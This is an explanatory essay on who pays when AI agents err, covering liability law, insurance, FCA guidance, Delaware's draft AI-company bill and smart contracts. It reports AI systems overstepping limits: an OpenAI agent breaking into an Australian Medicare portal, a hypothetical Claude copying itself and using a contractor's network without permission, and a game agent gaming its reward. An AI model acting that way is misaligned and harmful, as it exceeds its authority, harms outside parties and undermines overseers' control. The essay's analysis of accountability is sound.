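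In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending broke into an Australian government website. An ordinary customer who had asked that question could plausibly say that nobody would expect research to lead to a break-in. The provider would have a weaker excuse, because it tests its models and knows more about what they do under pressure.

### The provider answers for the product

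Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof that the manufacturer was careless. There is a good case for holding the providers of agents liable in the same way. A provider can test its agent before release and correct a fault for every customer at once, while a family booking a holiday can't inspect the model. The provider can also spread the cost of occasional failures across everyone who uses the agent.

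The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. A court deciding whether an AI system is defective must consider the system's ability to keep learning after release. The court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Companies can't use their terms of service to avoid this liability.

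But the family couldn't recover the $2,000 under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not a purely financial loss. They would have a better claim if the agent had deleted the family's photographs. American product liability law generally excludes purely financial losses too. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make other claims about AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

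A European family might do better under the 2015 Package Travel Directive, which makes a trader liable for errors in the booking process if it agreed to arrange a package, unless the traveller caused the error. An agent's provider could argue that it supplied software and never agreed to arrange anything, but that argument is weaker if the provider advertises an agent that plans and books holidays.

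A user's claim against the agent's provider depends mainly on their contract, and software companies commonly cap their liability. If the cap is a year's fees and the user pays $20 a month, the user can recover at most $240, although consumer law can override some unfair terms.

The main objection to making providers pay is that a bad result doesn't prove a defect. If a user says "next weekend" on a Thursday, people might disagree about which weekend that means. A provider that had to pay for every misunderstanding would charge more or have its agent ask far more questions. Courts would need a standard for how often an agent may misread instructions, and none exists for holiday bookings.

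### The party best able to prevent the loss answers

Wagman suggests asking which party could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Kolt proposes a similar test, which considers each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to pay for it afterwards.

The answer depends on how the mistake happened:

- If the user wrote "14 to 16 August" and the agent booked the following weekend, the provider could have prevented it with a simple comparison of dates.
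- If the user typed the wrong month, checking the message would have been cheaper than anything the provider could do.
- If the platform hid the fact that the fare was nonrefundable, it could have displayed it.
- If the airline's agent removed the bags without making that clear, the airline could have changed its agent.

The payment company looks like the wrong party to hold liable in all four cases, because it sees the amount and the payee but not the family's plans.

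The same reasoning can show which precautions are worth taking. If *p* is the chance of an error, *L* is the loss and *c* is the cost of preventing it, a precaution pays for itself when

*c* < *p* × *L*.

Suppose an agent picks the wrong dates once in 500 trips and each mistake costs $2,000. The expected loss is $4 a trip. Asking the user to confirm the dates takes a few seconds, so a provider that skips this step is probably being careless. Asking about 40 other details might take more of the user's time than the prevented losses are worth.

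The card industry's chip liability shift applied this idea without investigating each case. A chip protects a payment in a shop only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that reads it. Each side could choose whether to upgrade, so from October 2015 fraud losses in most American shops generally fell on the side that hadn't.

A similar rule for agents could assign losses based on whether each company sent and checked certain limits. The provider would bear the loss if it didn't send the family's travel dates with the order. The airline would bear it if its software received the dates but sold a ticket for other days. This rule would quickly settle who pays for the wrong weekend, but not whether a hotel 40 minutes from the beach was a reasonable choice, because that depends on judgment.

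### Bonds and insurance

A rule that makes the right party liable is of little use if that party can't pay. A bond guarantees victims a fixed sum. If the provider doesn't pay a valid claim, the company behind the bond pays and then tries to recover the money from the provider. An insurer bears the loss itself in return for a premium. The deposits that agents' owners make in AgentCity serve a similar purpose to a bond.

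In the holiday example, the provider could include a $5 fee in each booking and refund families when the agent gets the dates wrong. On the figures above, $4 would cover the expected losses and $1 would go towards running the scheme. The family would get its money without a long argument about who was at fault. Wagman expects more cover of this kind once the law allocates these losses clearly, because insurers can price a risk only when they know who bears it.

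One weakness is that agents' mistakes can happen all at once, whereas human travel agents rarely all make the same mistake on the same day. If 100,000 families use the agent and one in 500 gets the wrong weekend, 200 claims cost $400,000. If a faulty update makes one booking in five wrong, 20,000 claims cost $40 million. That risk gives insurers reason to be cautious, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has already issued optional exclusions for generative AI, which took effect in January 2026.

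Insurance can also make providers less careful. An insurer can limit this by making the provider pay the first part of each claim, or by charging more after repeated failures. British law already requires companies that initiate payments from customers' bank accounts to hold professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. But that cover is for faulty or unauthorised payments, so it might not help a family whose payments all went through correctly.

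### What legislatures and courts have decided

Since January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Utah has had a narrower rule for violations of its consumer protection laws since 2024.

In California, the holiday agent's provider therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent chose the weekend on its own. It could still argue that the loss was unforeseeable or partly the user's fault. The user would also need a valid legal claim, because the statute doesn't create a new right to compensation.

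A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar excuse in Moffatt v. Air Canada in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The case supports a claim over the missing bags, since a merchant's own software was at fault there too. It is less useful for the flights, because the family's agent made that mistake.

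In Quoine v. B2C2 (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had no right to cancel trades made by B2C2's software. A fault at the exchange had caused the trades to go through at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed them, arguing that they rested on a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. To decide what B2C2 knew, the court looked at the knowledge of the person who had programmed its software.

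By that reasoning, the family could undo its booking for mistake only if someone at the airline had known or suspected that the dates were wrong. The test is harder to apply to AI agents because B2C2's program followed fixed rules that a person had written, whereas nobody at an airline writes each offer that a language model makes.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling in Amazon v. Perplexity might also help the airline argue that the agent was the customer's tool. But that case was about access to a computer, and the judges didn't decide who pays for a tool's mistakes.

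### The Financial Conduct Authority's guidance

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has done more than most regulators to explain how existing rules apply to agents. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported in October that the FCA planned a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. On 24 November, the FCA published its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

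Banks and other regulated firms remain responsible for complying with the rules even if another company supplies the AI. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms must show they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks those systems create and how to control them. When a customer's agent contacts a bank, the bank should be able to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders and what liabilities it would take on.

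A company whose agent arranges credit, gives financial advice or provides payment services may fall under the FCA's rules, even if it calls itself a technology provider. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, adds that some products will need authorisation at launch and others later, as they develop. The FCA can intervene against companies that operate without the authorisation they need.

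An agent that only suggests a holiday is unlikely to need the FCA's permission, but one that also moves the family's money might. If the provider is a regulated firm, the Consumer Duty requires it to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. Booking the wrong dates is easy to foresee, so the provider has a reason to add a confirmation step. But a firm's responsibility for following the rules is different from a duty to refund $2,000, and the guidance doesn't divide losses among the five parties.

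The law firm Freshfields (2026) asks whether the Consumer Duty might effectively require banks to accommodate payments by agents when customers want them. If it does, a bank could face criticism for refusing an agent's payment and a claim for accepting it. Freshfields expects payment companies to share some of the risk with agent developers by contract.

Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) identifies a more basic gap in the law, which doesn't recognise any framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. The paper recommends dividing responsibility according to who controls each level of the system, such as the wallet. In the holiday example, the wallet company would be responsible for enforcing the $5,000 limit and the agent's provider for the dates.

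The FCA is still adding to its guidance. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 30 November 2026) reports that the regulator has outlined good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits. The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with companies and policymakers, but hasn't set a date. Merchants would welcome clearer rules. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* asked them who should be liable for a disputed £2,000 purchase by an agent, and describes them as "waiting to be told what to move towards".

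### The Medicare portal breach

All these approaches assume that the victim knows about the loss. The June 2026 break-in in Australia shows what can happen otherwise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, fails to get non-public data from one agency. It then breaks into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieves public and non-public data. |
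| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of agent runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September | Staff find the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a vulnerability. |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. |

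OpenAI was clearly the company responsible. It had built the agent, was running it for its own purposes and had left out safeguards that its public models usually have. It was both the principal and the provider, and it was well placed to prevent the break-in. Yet Services Australia received no warning for 83 days.

A registry alone wouldn't have shortened that delay. It helps a victim who has found signs of an agent identify whose it is, but Services Australia had nothing to look up until it knew about the incident. A legal duty to report would have helped more. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of recording the incident internally, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, almost four weeks sooner. The duty wouldn't have shortened the delay of nearly eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the incident. Reporting to a staffed emergency contact instead of a public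 inbox would have saved another day or two.

Compensation is also harder to settle than responsibility. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said none was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Patients therefore have no obvious loss to claim for. Services Australia could cite the cost of investigating the breach and securing the portal, but money wouldn't make up for the months it didn't know about the weakness.

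The consequences so far have been mainly political. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. The government has set up a taskforce and has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

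### Where the family could take its claim

The holiday user knows about the loss but may struggle to find anyone who can decide the whole dispute. Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman address this problem in a 2026 paper, "Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming", which AAA-ICDR summarises in *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* When a deal between agents goes wrong, it may be unclear what an agent agreed to, on whose authority, under what terms and in which jurisdiction. McCormack and Hoffman don't expect the market to solve this by itself. If companies wait, courts and regulators will apply doctrines not designed for AI agents, and the results will probably be expensive, inconsistent and hard to predict.

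They want the companies building agentic commerce to develop the legal infrastructure deliberately, together with the institutions that support it. McCormack runs the AAA-ICDR, which administers arbitrations and could gain business from such arrangements. The concern about inconsistent results is still reasonable, as the holiday example shows.

The family could bring three claims. It could dispute the card payment, and the bank could reject the claim because the user authorised the agent to pay. It could sue the airline in a small claims court and lose because the airline supplied the tickets. It could then take the agent's provider to arbitration, if the provider's terms require that, and recover only $240 because of the cap. Each decision might be correct under the relevant contract, but the family would still be $1,760 short. Neither the bank nor the court would have considered whether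 the agent misread the dates.

A single arbitration could deal with all of this if the provider, airline and payment company agreed in advance to take part. The arbitrator could compare the user's original request with the signed mandates and the airline's records, and divide the loss. But the fees would have to be low for a $2,000 claim to be worthwhile, and the companies shouldn't choose the arbitrator without the customer's agreement. Arbitration is also usually private, so the next family with the same problem would learn little from the result. Court judgments are slower but public, and other judges can follow them.

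In Britain, if the provider is an authorised financial firm, customers can also take complaints about regulated services to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for them and decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. The provider would probably object that only the payment was a regulated service, not the choice of weekend. The ombudsman would then have to decide whether an agent's payment can be separated from the decision to make it.

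## Companies run by AI agents

A family whose agent books the wrong flights can't sue the agent, because software lacks legal personhood and so can't own property, make contracts, or sue and be sued in its own name. Companies can do all of these, so several proposals would let an agent run a company, which would hold the money, make the contracts and be liable for the losses.

### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* calls its version an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents operate. The paper opens with a story set in 2030, where a user lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's connection without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

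The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which links an action to a human, from "thick" identity, which links it to a particular AI actor with its own stable goals, so that the law can penalise that actor and not another. The paper argues that finding the human isn't enough. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse for the law to reach only Wal-Mart, since the employee could most easily have prevented it. Similarly, users and providers often can't foresee or watch every decision an AI agent makes.

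An A-corp would work like this:

1. A human forms the company. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), the law would require disclosure of the real owners and a public record of any change.
2. The owner gives a managing agent a secure digital certificate that is unique to the company.
3. The manager passes narrower permissions to other agents as it sees fit.
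4. A contract or payment counts as the company's act only if it carries the certificate.

A supplier then doesn't need to know which of a hundred copies of an agent placed an order. It checks the certificate, and if the company doesn't pay, the supplier claims against the company's assets.

For thick identity, the paper relies on incentives. Money doesn't motivate agents by default, but an agent needs computing power to pursue any goal, and the company would own that computing power. A manager that wants to keep it has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and to avoid harms for which the company would owe damages. Companies that chose their agents badly would eventually run out of money. These predictions are theoretical and assume that agents plan far enough ahead to protect the company's assets.

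The certificate is also more useful for contracts than for break-ins. The agents in the story got onto other people's networks with default passwords, which they could do without a certificate. The contractor would need other evidence to link the intrusion to a company, such as records of who rented the computers the agents ran on.

### Who could form one in Delaware

Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, so its company law matters well beyond the state. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a Delaware House of Representatives draft bill dated 2 June 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. For now, AICs could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which approved businesses test something under supervision, with some rules waived.

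Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member, and would not be allowed to own another AIC. The chapter on AICs allows the member to be an individual, but the sandbox chapter accepts only applicants that are Delaware entities, such as corporations.

Applicants would have to describe the risks, list the rules they want waived, explain how they would wind down the test and prove that both they and the AIC have enough capital. They would also have to swear that they can shut the agent down. A committee with ten voting members would normally decide within 30 days. It could waive a rule only if the agency in charge of it agreed, and it could not waive criminal or consumer protection law.

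Applicants could not appeal the committee's decision. The secretary of state would chair the committee, and the chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court would have a seat. The chief justice's role is awkward because the Supreme Court hears appeals from the state's Court of Chancery, where disputes over an AIC's transactions would go.

### What the agent and the owner decide

An AIC could pursue any lawful business except banking, within the purpose stated in its founding certificate.

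| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Daily business, including contracts | Agent |
| Paying profits to the owner | Agent or owner |
| The company's stated purpose | Owner |
| The agent's design and training | Owner |
| Suing to enforce the company's rights | Owner |
| Closing the company voluntarily | Owner |

The agent could sign a contract but could not sue a customer who broke it. If the company lost its agent, the owner would have to run the business and appoint another agent within 30 days.

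The agent would have to document each of its actions in a signed record. But the draft defines signing to include attaching any "electronic symbol" while intending to approve a record, so a typed name might be enough. A typed name is much weaker than the A-corp's certificate, and it wouldn't show which copy of the agent had acted.

The draft presumes that an AIC knows any fact its agent holds or can derive, and that the agent intended any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. This settles a question that troubled the court in Quoine v. B2C2, which had to look at what a programmer knew.

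### Capital, disclosure and dissolution

An AIC would have to be "adequately capitalized". If *A* is its total assets, *L* its liabilities (including possible future ones), *C* its cash and near-cash, and *M* a minimum set by the secretary of state, then it needs

*A* > *L* + *M* and *C* ≥ *M*.

It must also have enough capital for its type of business and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. The draft gives no figure for *M* and makes insurance optional.

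In return, the owner would not generally be liable for the company's debts. If the company had adequate capital at the time of the harm, a court also could not hold the owner liable just because the AIC was the owner's instrument or agent. The owner would lose this protection if it used the company for fraud or for conduct it should have known was illegal, or if it let the company do business it should have known was outside the stated purpose.

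Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose its owner's name and registration number, the liability shield, the expected end date of the test, and where to complain. The draft allows tests only with counterparties, which it defines as entities, so individuals are excluded. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) gives Andon Market as its example of an AI-run business. At this San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna sets prices and hires staff. Read literally, the draft would not let an AIC test a shop like that on ordinary shoppers.

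Each test could last up to 24 months, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. The secretary of state could suspend a test at once and order the company dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the owner was breaking the law, exceeding the approved purpose or harming Delaware residents. The owner could appeal to the committee but no further. Creditors could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that had too little capital.

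Some claimants would have three years to sue after the company published notice of its dissolution, but the owner would have to keep records for only two years after leaving the sandbox, so the evidence might be gone by the time a late claimant sued. Records that companies gave the regulators would also be exempt from public-records requests, although the committee would have to publish a final report.

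### Congress asks questions

Delaware's legislature started this process with a joint resolution in 2025. The Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) noted that the sandbox would still need a law. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) then worked on a framework, drawing on a group formed by the secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez. As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly, according to Quinn. To pass, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

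On 26 October, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. He asked for documents on safety assessments and industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting states' AI initiatives. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, has "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency" in its title. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Meyer's office was reviewing the letter and that the bill was likely to be introduced next year.

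The question about industry is fair. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that Patibanda-Sanchez, who would run the programme, presented it in an article written with John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, the firm building it. Delaware also has money at stake, since corporate taxes and fees provide about a third of its revenue.

### Argentina's version

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a "non-human corporation", which Hadfield and colleagues describe as a form of A-corp. They report that his bill was before the Argentine Congress in late August 2026. But Pearson (2026) reports in *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* that human shareholders would be optional, which is a large difference. Delaware would always have an owner to find, question and order to add capital. A company without an owner might have assets to seize, but it would not solve the thin identity problem.

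Milei calls limited liability "a precondition for their existence". The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that an AI chief executive might do anything to avoid bankruptcy, since it has no money of its own to lose and no body to imprison. Harari's worry and the A-corp's incentives both depend on the agent caring whether its company survives. Such an agent might obey the law to avoid damages while the company is healthy, then take reckless risks when the company is nearly bankrupt.

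### A loss larger than the company

Suppose an AIC arranges refrigerated transport for food companies. It has $300,000, all in cash, and owes $50,000. If the minimum capital is $200,000, it passes both numerical tests. Its agent then sends a carrier the wrong temperature, and $900,000 of fish spoils. If the AIC is liable for the full loss, it owes $950,000.

The shield suggests that the creditors can share only the $300,000. But under the draft, the owner also "must make additional capital contributions as necessary" to keep the company adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. If the duty still applies after the accident, the owner has to add more than $850,000 to bring the assets above $1.15 million.

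| Owner's position | Available to creditors | Fish seller receives | Fish seller's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no duty to add money | $300,000 | $284,000 | $616,000 |
| Must add money but has only $100,000 | $400,000 | $379,000 | $521,000 |
| Must add money and can | Over $1.15 million | $900,000 | $0 |

(The first two rows assume that all creditors share in proportion to what they are owed.)

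Under the third row, the owner would keep little of the limited liability the draft promises, so a court might read the duty more narrowly. The legislature should settle this before passing the bill, because the answer determines whether the owner risks a fixed sum or nearly everything it has. Even the broad reading helps only if the owner has money. An applicant must prove it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but the draft doesn't expressly require it to stay that way.

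### Is the new company needed?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the supporters' case in their Fortune commentary, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They argue that a legal form makes an agent's conduct traceable and creates "a defined target" for damages. Spotlight Delaware reports that supporters also want to see how autonomous businesses operate. Hadfield and colleagues add that other businesses may be reluctant to deal with an agent-run company they can't sue for breach of contract.

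A new entity could also help when it is hard to blame anyone else. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson gives the example of a model that someone has modified or merged with another developer's model. The original developer may not be at fault, and it may not always make sense to blame the user either.

Critics reply that the law can already reach the people involved. Hadfield and colleagues, who set out both sides, mention tort, property law and existing companies, and warn that owners could offload liability onto an agent. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that Delaware's shield looked too generous and wasn't fully justified. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, would ban companies run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly be useful for crime. *How to Count AIs* responds that governments could make access to American markets and computing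 power depend on following the rules.

The critics are right that the fish seller would have someone to sue even without an AIC. An ordinary limited liability company that used an agent to arrange transport could make the same contract and be sued for breaking it. Nay himself argued in a 2023 essay in *Science* that several states' laws don't clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company. But the availability of ordinary companies also weakens the complaint about offloading, because an owner can already put an agent in one with few assets. Delaware would at least require minimum capital, a registration number and a warning to customers.

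In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach treats limited liability as a reward for registering an agent. Courts could still disregard the company and hold its owner liable ("piercing the veil"). Delaware's draft restricts that remedy when the company has adequate capital, so owners' liability depends heavily on how high the secretary of state sets the minimum capital.

The warning helps the fish seller, who can demand insurance or go elsewhere, but not a stranger whose computer the agent breaks into. Compulsory insurance for harm to outsiders would protect that stranger better than a fixed minimum of $200,000.

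### The charter and the off switch

Both schemes combine software with powers that only a state has:

| Task | Software or the owner's technical controls | The state |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that the company acted | Certificate in an A-corp, signed record in an AIC | Makes the act legally binding on the company |
| Keeping to the stated purpose | Limits on what the agent can do | Can dissolve a company that goes beyond it |
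| Keeping money for claims | Payment limits, if the owner adds them | Sets the minimum and enforces contributions |
| Ending the business | Shutting down the agent | Revokes approval and orders dissolution |

Delaware can dissolve a company without any help from its agent. After that, the company exists only to settle its affairs, so the agent has no authority to take on new business. It may still be able to, because a dissolution order doesn't stop a program or close its accounts with suppliers. To shut the agent down, Delaware would rely on the owner's sworn statement that it can terminate the agent. Revoking an A-corp's certificate would help if other companies' software checked for revocation, but a copy of the agent on another computer could keep doing anything that didn't require a certificate.

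## Whether technical controls can replace governance

A company's agent stops when software refuses its requests, not when an order dissolves the company. Good enough technical controls might therefore replace much of what courts and regulators do.

### The case for code

Software is far faster than any court. Uchibeke's payment check took 53 milliseconds, while Amazon v. Perplexity took nine months to go from complaint to an appeal ruling on one temporary order. Software also treats every request alike. A $500 limit blocks a $501 payment no matter who requests it, whereas an official may favour a friend. The limit works the same way in Madrid and Osaka, so a buyer and a seller needn't worry about which country's courts would hear a dispute. Both can read the program before they deal, and neither has to trust an official to apply it honestly.

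Another reason is that, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out, dismissal and liability don't deter an agent itself, so the law has to reach the person behind it. A control that blocks a payment works regardless of who that person is.

The slogan for this position, "code is law", comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* appeared in 1999. Lessig argued that software regulates behaviour online much as walls and locks do offline. A website that requires a real name to post restricts anonymous speech, even if no statute mentions it. He meant this as a warning, though later enthusiasts turned it into a recommendation. People write the code and choose whose interests it serves, and Lessig wanted the public to have a say in those choices.

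They also drew on the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who proposed "smart contracts" in the 1990s. Szabo's model was the vending machine, which takes a coin and releases a drink without the buyer and owner having to trust each other. Ethereum, a blockchain that launched in 2015, let anyone publish such programs and put money in them.

### The attack on The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that existed as a program on Ethereum. People who bought its tokens could vote on which projects to fund. According to HuffPost, it sold 1.15 billion tokens for 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, between 30 April and 28 May 2016. JD Supra (2017) reports that the sale raised about $150 million and that an attacker took about $50 million before the fund had financed any projects.

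Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, a post that one of Ethereum's founders wrote on 17 June, the day of the attack, described the method. An investor who wanted to leave could call a function named "split", which moved their share of the ether into a new "child" fund. The attacker's program used it like this:

1. It asked to split off its share.
2. The DAO moved the ether into the child fund.
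3. Before The DAO had reduced the attacker's balance to zero, the attacker's program asked again.
4. The balance still showed the full amount, so The DAO paid again.

Ethereum ran the program as written, and the program allowed the withdrawals. On a strict reading of "code is law", the ether now belonged to the attacker.

Many Ethereum users refused to accept that, and they had time to object because the child fund's rules locked the ether in for about 27 days. Buterin's post proposed a "soft fork", a software update that would make the network reject any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or its child funds. This would have frozen the money without reversing anything. A week later, Szilágyi (2016) wrote in *DAO Wars* that it took a surprising amount of debate to agree on such a large issue. Meanwhile, Fortune (2016) reports, a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried to steal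 the ether back and partly succeeded.

Developers then turned to a "hard fork", an update that would directly change who held the ether. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that no single body could make that decision, including the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development. The foundation looked to the community instead. In the carbonvote, an online poll of ether holders, 87% favoured the fork, according to Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*.

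The fork took place on 20 July, at block 1,920,000. The attacker and the friendly hackers had moved about 12 million ether into funds, and the fork transferred it to a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. In *Hard Fork Completed*, Buterin (2016) reported that roughly 85% of miners, the operators who process Ethereum's transactions, were running the new version. Investors had already recovered about 4.5 million ether.

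### Those who refused

Anyone could decline the update, and some people did. They kept the original chain running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's withdrawals still stand. Ethereum Classic's declaration of independence states that "Code is law" and that nobody may reverse the ledger's history for any reason.

The declaration says that rescuing the investors felt right at first. But Ethereum had promised programs that would run exactly as written, without third-party interference. If a majority can take someone's ether because it disapproves of how they got it, nobody's ether is completely safe. The declaration also calls the carbonvote unrepresentative and criticizes the foundation's leaders for describing the poll as unofficial, then contradicting themselves a day before deciding to fork.

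These objections are serious, and the ones about process resemble complaints about courts and elections. The fork settled a dispute, overrode a rule and took property, all of which institutions do. But the attacker had no hearing, and Ethereum had no established procedure for deciding the next case. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) committed the foundation's resources to the new chain, citing the carbonvote and the number of applications that had moved to it. He added that the foundation had never opposed others running separate versions.

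Code can be final, as it was on the original chain, but only as long as people choose to run it. The remedy also depended on unusual conditions. A third of the fund's money was at stake, and the 27-day lock left time to recover it. Someone whose agent loses $30 to a faulty contract can't expect a network to change its software.

On the day of the attack, Buterin advised programmers not to put more than about $10 million into a contract until the community had more experience with such bugs. He made an exception for systems that the community could easily correct with a fork. The advice was sensible, but it relies on people being able to overrule the code.

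The government didn't treat the code as the only law either. In July 2017, the US securities regulator warned that "virtual" organisations selling digital assets must follow federal securities law (SEC, 2017). According to HuffPost, automation and smart contracts don't change those obligations.

### Gaps in any rule written in advance

Research on incomplete contracts suggests that even programmers good enough to avoid The DAO's mistake could not write rules in advance for every situation.

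A complete contract would state what each side must do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why people rarely, if ever, manage to write one. Their example is a seemingly complete order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200. Neither side means that the seller must deliver even if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

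A human contract may omit a situation because nobody thought of it, because covering a remote possibility would cost more than it is worth, or because a court couldn't verify whether it had happened. One side may not mention a risk because doing so would reveal useful information. People sometimes leave a term open on purpose, expecting to renegotiate it or have a judge fill it in when more is known. Human contracts work despite these gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms.

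Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to reward functions, the scoring rules that developers use to train AI systems. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and its boat circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

The argument also applies to smart contracts, but their gaps are harder to see. If a paper contract doesn't mention hurricanes, the parties or a court can decide what should happen. A program produces some result for every request it accepts. The DAO's code paid out on the attacker's second request. Nobody had wanted it to, but nothing in the program marked the payment as a mistake.

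Many useful rules need little interpretation. Someone who writes a $500 spending cap has to decide whether tax counts, which exchange rate applies to a price in euros and whether a refund restores the allowance, but each answer takes about a line. *Law at the Speed of AI* divides contract terms in a similar way. It treats value ceilings, expiry dates and access permissions as suited to fixed code, and leaves in ordinary language the terms on whether a message was misleading or whether an agent kept to the spirit of its instructions.

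Spending caps are nearly enough for a lot of everyday shopping, but a precise rule usually leaves out most of what its author cares about. A daily cap of $500, for example, lets an agent buy a $900 pair of lenses by paying half before midnight and half after. A fix is easy to program, but choosing the right one requires someone who knows what the cap was for and has the authority to change it.

### When only the law is left

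Laws also have limits when no technical control can detect or stop a breach in time. Suppose a hospital's agent sends patient records to a supplier's agent, and the supplier copies them before anyone notices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that an organisation can't undo such a transfer alone. It needs the recipient's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or a court, all of which work at human speed.

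A court can order compensation and forbid the supplier to use or sell the records, though it can't guarantee that every copy disappears. A statute can require the hospital to tell its patients. Much of the law's effect comes before any breach, because the hospital's managers know these consequences in advance and so have a reason to restrict what the agent can send.

*Law at the Speed of AI* illustrates this with speeding. Few drivers have read the traffic regulations, but many slow down because they have paid a fine or seen someone else pay one. An agent doesn't learn from a fine in this way. If a regulator fines the hospital, the agent will probably do the same thing again unless someone at the hospital changes the agent.

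The law therefore still depends on someone discovering the breach and tracing it to a person or company that can be penalised. In the Cournot experiment, a written ban without penalties barely reduced collusion.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, turning to the law after technical controls had failed. The lawsuit follows several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. It seeks civil penalties and an injunction. A victory wouldn't undo the break-in, but an injunction could require OpenAI to add safeguards inside its own systems, which Hugging Face's software could not do.

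### Who is able to act

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* for the Australian government in August 2026. Its framework sorts uses of agents into three tiers by the minimum governance the interacting agents share.

| Tier | What the agents share | Why one side trusts the other | Who can act when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
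| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | It knows where every agent came from | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Their organisations have accepted a common framework | The framework vouches for participants | Each organisation for its own agents, and the framework for what passes between them |
| Open environment | No central authority | It has verified the other side, or it has no trust | Each organisation for itself, and groups that cooperate voluntarily |

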